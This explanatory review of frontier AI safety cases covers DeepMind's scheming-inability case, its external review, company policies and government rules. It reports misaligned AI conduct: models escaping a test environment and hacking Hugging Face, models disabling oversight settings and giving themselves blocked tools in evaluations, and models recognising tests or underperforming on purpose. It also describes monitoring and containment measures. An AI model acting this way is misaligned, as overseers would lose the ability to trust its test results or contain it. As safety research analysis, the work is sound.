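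Buhl, Hilton and colleagues state in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They list several open questions, including how to word the main claim, how far test results generalise, and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases in other industries normally include an assessment of confidence. One method, from the Assurance 2.0 framework, is to compare how likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a model without some dangerous skill would fail a test 95% of the time, while a model with the skill would fail 50% of the time because it used the skill badly or hid it. Failure then raises the odds that the skill is absent by a factor of only 1.9. Failing ten such tests would be strong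 evidence if the tests were independent, but if they all measured the same thing, the other nine would add little to the first.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

The most useful test of these ideas is a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025. They argued that the company's models, when used inside the company, were almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend).

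The argument has two parts. The first is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out its own circumstances and make use of them. The second is that tests show the model lacks one or the other. The required level of stealth is based on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill.

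DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 situational awareness challenges and five stealth challenges. In one type of awareness challenge, the model must notice that a setting prevents it from doing its task and change the setting, for example by turning off a swear-word filter to write an angry email. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules if an overseer does not catch it.

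According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model never succeeded in 50 attempts at eight of the 11 awareness challenges. Its highest success rate on the other three was 42%, on a task where it had to give itself access to a disabled tool. It rarely succeeded at three of the stealth challenges, but it succeeded about 44% of the time on one that involved sabotaging a decision and about 35% of the time on one that involved finding a pattern in oversight. The report describes this as similar to human performance. The safety case therefore depended on the model's poor situational awareness and its weakness in some kinds of stealth.

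### What the external reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument. The six reviewers each worked roughly one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

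The reviewers had trouble establishing the scope and purpose of Google DeepMind's safety case. It did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

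The reviewers then disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often deliberate sabotage would succeed, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage.

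The reviewers also objected to treating the absence of either ability as sufficient. A model with poor situational awareness might find all the information it needs in its instructions, its stored memory or the files it can open. A series of steps that each look harmless might escape notice even if the model is not very good at concealment. DeepMind had mainly tested the model alone, whereas the reviewers described a deployed system with 11 components, including tools, memory, monitors and the people in charge.

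The test results were also weaker evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 awareness challenges depended on the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately confirmed that the model lacked the abilities tested, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked those that would matter in use. They tried the Assurance 2.0 method of weighing evidence and valued the discipline of the exercise more than its results. They reported no numbers because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

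Better tests would still have left a large gap. Developers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹, and the reviewers know of no way to do this only by testing a system from the outside. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. The reviewers want developers to add evidence about how they control changes to their models, protect their testing software from tampering and respond to commercial pressure.

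DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the weaknesses, including its small human comparison group and the possibility of a model deliberately underperforming. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field, but they complain that DeepMind neither measured the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They also hold that a completed case should contain no unresolved defeaters. That standard is harsh for a document that may never have supported a decision, but it would be appropriate for a safety case that did support a release.

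Most of their recommendations to developers would give reviewers something definite to examine. A developer should state which decision the case supports, describe the whole system and its users, and supply a log of hazards with a target for reducing each risk. It should publish how it designed its tests and what it did to detect deliberate underperformance. Trusted reviewers should be able to run tests themselves and read the model's logs, under confidentiality where necessary. The company should sign the case as its author, because criticism is easier to give and accept when the document doesn't name individual employees.

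The developer should also state what would make the case expire. DeepMind had limited its case to immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable criteria. The company also had an incentive to improve situational awareness, because it makes a model more useful. The review appeared in April 2026, long after the four months had passed. One round of review alone had taken three months, so a company that releases models every few months would have to involve reviewers well before a model is finished. Also in April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a level for tracking stealth and situational awareness.

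### Models that recognise tests

The reviewers' worry about deliberate underperformance has become more pressing, because models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

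Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's safety case, scored 0.76. This shows that the model had some of the relevant knowledge, which DeepMind's challenges could easily miss because they emphasise changing settings. The score is consistent with DeepMind's results, since recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted and exploiting it.

The evidence on whether models act on this knowledge is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing suspicions that it was being tested, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another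 in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicions in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), but such counts are unreliable because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

This matters most for trustworthiness arguments, which developers will need more often as inability arguments stop holding. If a model may have recognised a test, its good behaviour there is evidence of how it behaves under observation, and the developer needs further evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Inability arguments are also weaker if a model can recognise a test of dangerous skills and fail it on purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the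 model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

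## Whether companies and governments took safety cases up

Buhl and colleagues ended their paper with recommendations specific enough to check. They recommended that developers write safety cases for their next generation of systems, starting when they plan a training run and updating the case after release. For later generations, the paper recommended that developers promise not to deploy a system until its safety case has passed internal review. It also suggested they consider making that promise for the next generation, since nobody knew how capable it would be. Its other recommendations were that developers build up staff who can write and review safety cases, share the results with governments, perhaps publish redacted versions, and develop common methods with other companies.

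"Safety cases for frontier AI" asked less of governments than of companies. It recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases, set up a secure way to receive them, fund research such as templates and case studies, and support outside organisations that can help with writing and review. It asked governments only to consider using safety cases to enforce safety law. Buhl and colleagues thought this more appropriate once basic best practices exist and the regulator has people able to judge a case.

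Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken up safety cases in different ways. Each has done some combination of using the term, committing to write a safety case before a decision, and publishing one.

### Google DeepMind's commitment

Google DeepMind came closest to following the paper's main recommendation, a little over three months after the paper appeared. Its framework was based on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without measures to prevent it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced a stricter procedure for models that reach such a level in an area of misuse. The company would develop safeguards and a safety case, defined as an assessable argument that the severe risks had been reduced to an acceptable level. The model could go on general release only after a corporate governance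 body had reviewed and approved the case.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the safety case but gives it a smaller role. It adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. At either tier, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards (the residual risk), but it adds a "supplemental safety case" only at a critical level. The governance body then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, based partly on the safety case.

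Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches neither tier, because it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. The company makes this inability argument once for all its models. To support it, the framework explains in general terms that the company chose the levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and finding the least ability each would require. Buhl and colleagues wanted a safety case to defend the argument for each system.

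The new level for stealth and situational awareness is in the lower tier. Under DeepMind's present policy, a model that reaches it gets periodic risk assessments, but no safety case unless it also reaches a critical level. Yet the company's most closely examined safety case, its scheming case, addresses the danger of stealth and situational awareness.

For misuse, version 3.1 also lets DeepMind conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a well-protected model achieves little when attackers can use a badly protected one. But once one company has released a poorly protected model, every competitor has an argument for releasing something similar, and nobody has to show that the total risk is acceptable. "Safety cases for frontier AI" does allow arguments by comparison,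 but its example uses a human driver as the benchmark, which is much better than using the least careful company in the industry.

DeepMind's rules are stricter for models that speed up or automate AI research. For these, the company does not list rival models among the factors for judging a deployment, and it must review high-risk internal uses as well as external releases. The safety case restricts how DeepMind uses such a model, but the company can continue developing it without this review.

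DeepMind's framework gives outsiders little to examine. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying who sits on it or how independent they are. The company aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and might share, for example, model information, test results and mitigation plans. It is unclear whether DeepMind has published a safety case under this procedure. The scheming case may not count, because its external reviewers could not tell whether it had supported a release decision.

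### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's policy once required something close to safety cases, though it used other words. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the company could keep the weaker set of safeguards for a model only if it made an "affirmative case" that the model was far enough below a dangerous threshold. For a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

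Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It recommended strong arguments for safety for the whole industry, but Anthropic did not commit to following that recommendation alone. Anthropic instead committed to publishing risk reports, with external review. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept this division.

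Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stopped alone might only hand the lead to less careful ones. Google DeepMind similarly warns in version 3.1 that some safeguards do society much less good if other companies do not adopt them. This reasoning has some force, but following it means giving up the part of a safety case that is hardest for a company to accept. The paper proposes that a developer that cannot make a safety case should not deploy, whereas Anthropic's present policy requires such a developer to describe the risk honestly but still allows it to go ahead.

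Greenblatt recommended something close to this in 2025, and for much the same reason, since he doubted that companies would stop when a safety argument failed. Publishing the risk reports has already allowed outsiders to correct them. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating AI research. The error is serious because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix the other problems the report covers. It is also evidence for external review, as the company had not corrected it before publication. But METR's finding came about three months after the report, and a reviewer working at that pace could not have informed a release in August.

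Anthropic has still published more of this kind of reasoning than its policy's wording suggests. In its 2025 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, it argued for a conclusion about that specific model and laid out the steps so that others could criticize them, though the report came too late to inform the model's release.

### OpenAI and safety cases for training

OpenAI set out its approach after its models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

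OpenAI followed on 28 September with the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts anyone can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

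Buhl and colleagues treated training decisions as secondary to deployment. The July break-in is a good argument for reversing that order, because the models did the damage during a test inside OpenAI, and a safety case that covered only their release to customers would not have applied.

A safety case for training also needs a different argument, one that depends mainly on control. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. A developer can hardly argue that an unfinished model is trustworthy, and an inability argument may fail partway through the run because training is meant to make the model more capable.

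The guidelines cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account for a Chinese financial news site:

- **Alignment training:** OpenAI would review training data and fix tasks that a model can win by cheating. It would also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
- **Containment:** the company would secure both the isolated environments in which models run and the research systems that host them, attack these defences regularly to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter.
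- **Monitoring:** automated monitors would look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically.

The automatic stop is well designed because it does not rely on a manager under commercial pressure to decide that an alarm is worth a delay. But the monitors are only required to catch kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knows about, and the safety case has to cover unknown kinds too.

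The review process addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson and Hawkins worried about. After a team writes its safety case, someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Under the proposal, internal oversight bodies should also be able to read the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them. The company should have a plan to pause all the affected training at once if a new security flaw or other discovery might invalidate the case.

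IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes two further measures. The leaders responsible for a training run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The company would also track everything a misaligned model had been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that it could undo the effects. This tracking would be hard to add after an incident, and a safety case limited to one model could easily omit it.

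OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. According to IT之家, it announced on about the same day that it was pausing training of its latest models. On 23 October the company described new offline environments for training and testing, and how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences. It is unclear whether a reviewed safety case and a dissenting report came before the resumption. Better containment could be strong evidence in a safety case, but somebody still has to argue that it is enough for these models.

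The company's capacity to write and review safety cases is also uncertain. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company dismissed them in autumn 2026 and that Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. They warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The three are describing their own case, but their warning bears on the guidelines because a dissenting report is of little use if its author fears the consequences.

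Outside reviewers could make up for some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### The three policies against the five conditions

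The five conditions for a safety case give a mixed result for each company:

| Condition | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the risk is acceptable | Yes, though for misuse the company may compare itself with rivals | Reports assess the overall risk, but a strong argument for safety is only an industry recommendation | The documents argue about risk, with a full safety case as a distant aim |
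| Burden of proof on the developer | Once a model reaches a capability level | Not as a commitment that Anthropic makes alone | Yes, before training starts or continues |
| Explicit argument | At critical levels | To some extent, in the risk reports | Yes, and a dissenting report must challenge it |
| Stated scope | A model and its deployment, with updates as new information arrives | The company's models together | A training run, with a pause if a discovery undermines the case |
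| Review before the decision | Yes, by an internal body | External review, but METR's finding came months after the August report | Yes, by senior staff who can each refuse |

OpenAI's guidelines describe the most complete process, but they are the newest and least tested. DeepMind has made the firmest commitment to write a safety case before release, at least for the most dangerous models. Anthropic has committed to less than either but has shown outsiders more of its reasoning. None of the three has clearly published a safety case that independent reviewers examined before the company made the decision the case was meant to support.

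### What governments require

The European Union comes closest to requiring safety cases by law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and one way they can show compliance is by following a Code of Practice from 2025. Companies that sign the code, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, they must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the margin of safety. They must also state what conditions would invalidate that justification and explain how they decided to proceed.

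These requirements cover the outcome, the argument and much of the scope. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the arrangement is weaker than the one for British nuclear power or offshore oil. It is closer to the paper's option in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that cannot block deployment, although the AI Act lets the EU act against a company later.

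California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but a company can comply with the law by following a weak one. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to close this gap.

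OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. The framework covers released models, and it covers models used only inside the company when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in two months later showed that a lot can go wrong before a model is released.

Britain has no law that requires safety cases for AI. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee recommended that developers provide evidence before they release a model. The recommendation does not bind the government, and a duty to provide evidence would not settle who has to argue from that evidence that the model is safe.

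### How much the paper contributed

The paper's clearest influence has been on definitions. Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, both use the Buhl and Clymer papers to define safety cases. They add that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work where they include safety cases in their frameworks. If so, the companies knew of the research, but they might have done the same without it.

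DeepMind's 2025 update is the most plausible example of a direct effect on policy. It adopted the paper's central recommendation soon after the paper came out, and two of the people who developed the update, Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, had given feedback on the paper and so knew its argument. But their comments may instead have influenced the paper, and DeepMind had shown interest in safety cases before the paper appeared. The announcement of the update does not mention the paper. Version 3.1 lists documents that informed it, including a British government paper, work by METR and other companies' policies, but not Buhl et al.

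The evidence that the paper influenced Anthropic is weaker. "Safety cases for frontier AI" cited Anthropic's 2024 policy as a sign that developers were already interested in safety cases. Since then, the company has moved away from making its own decisions depend on a strong safety argument, the opposite of what the paper recommended.

The break-in was the immediate reason for OpenAI's guidelines, but the idea of safety cases probably reached the company through its staff as much as through papers. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Tomek Korbak, another of the three dismissed researchers, had helped Goemans and Buhl write the cyber template in 2024. OpenAI's safety staff therefore probably knew the research well, but these connections do not show that the 2024 paper led to the guidelines. There is even less evidence connecting the paper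 to the European, Californian or British measures.
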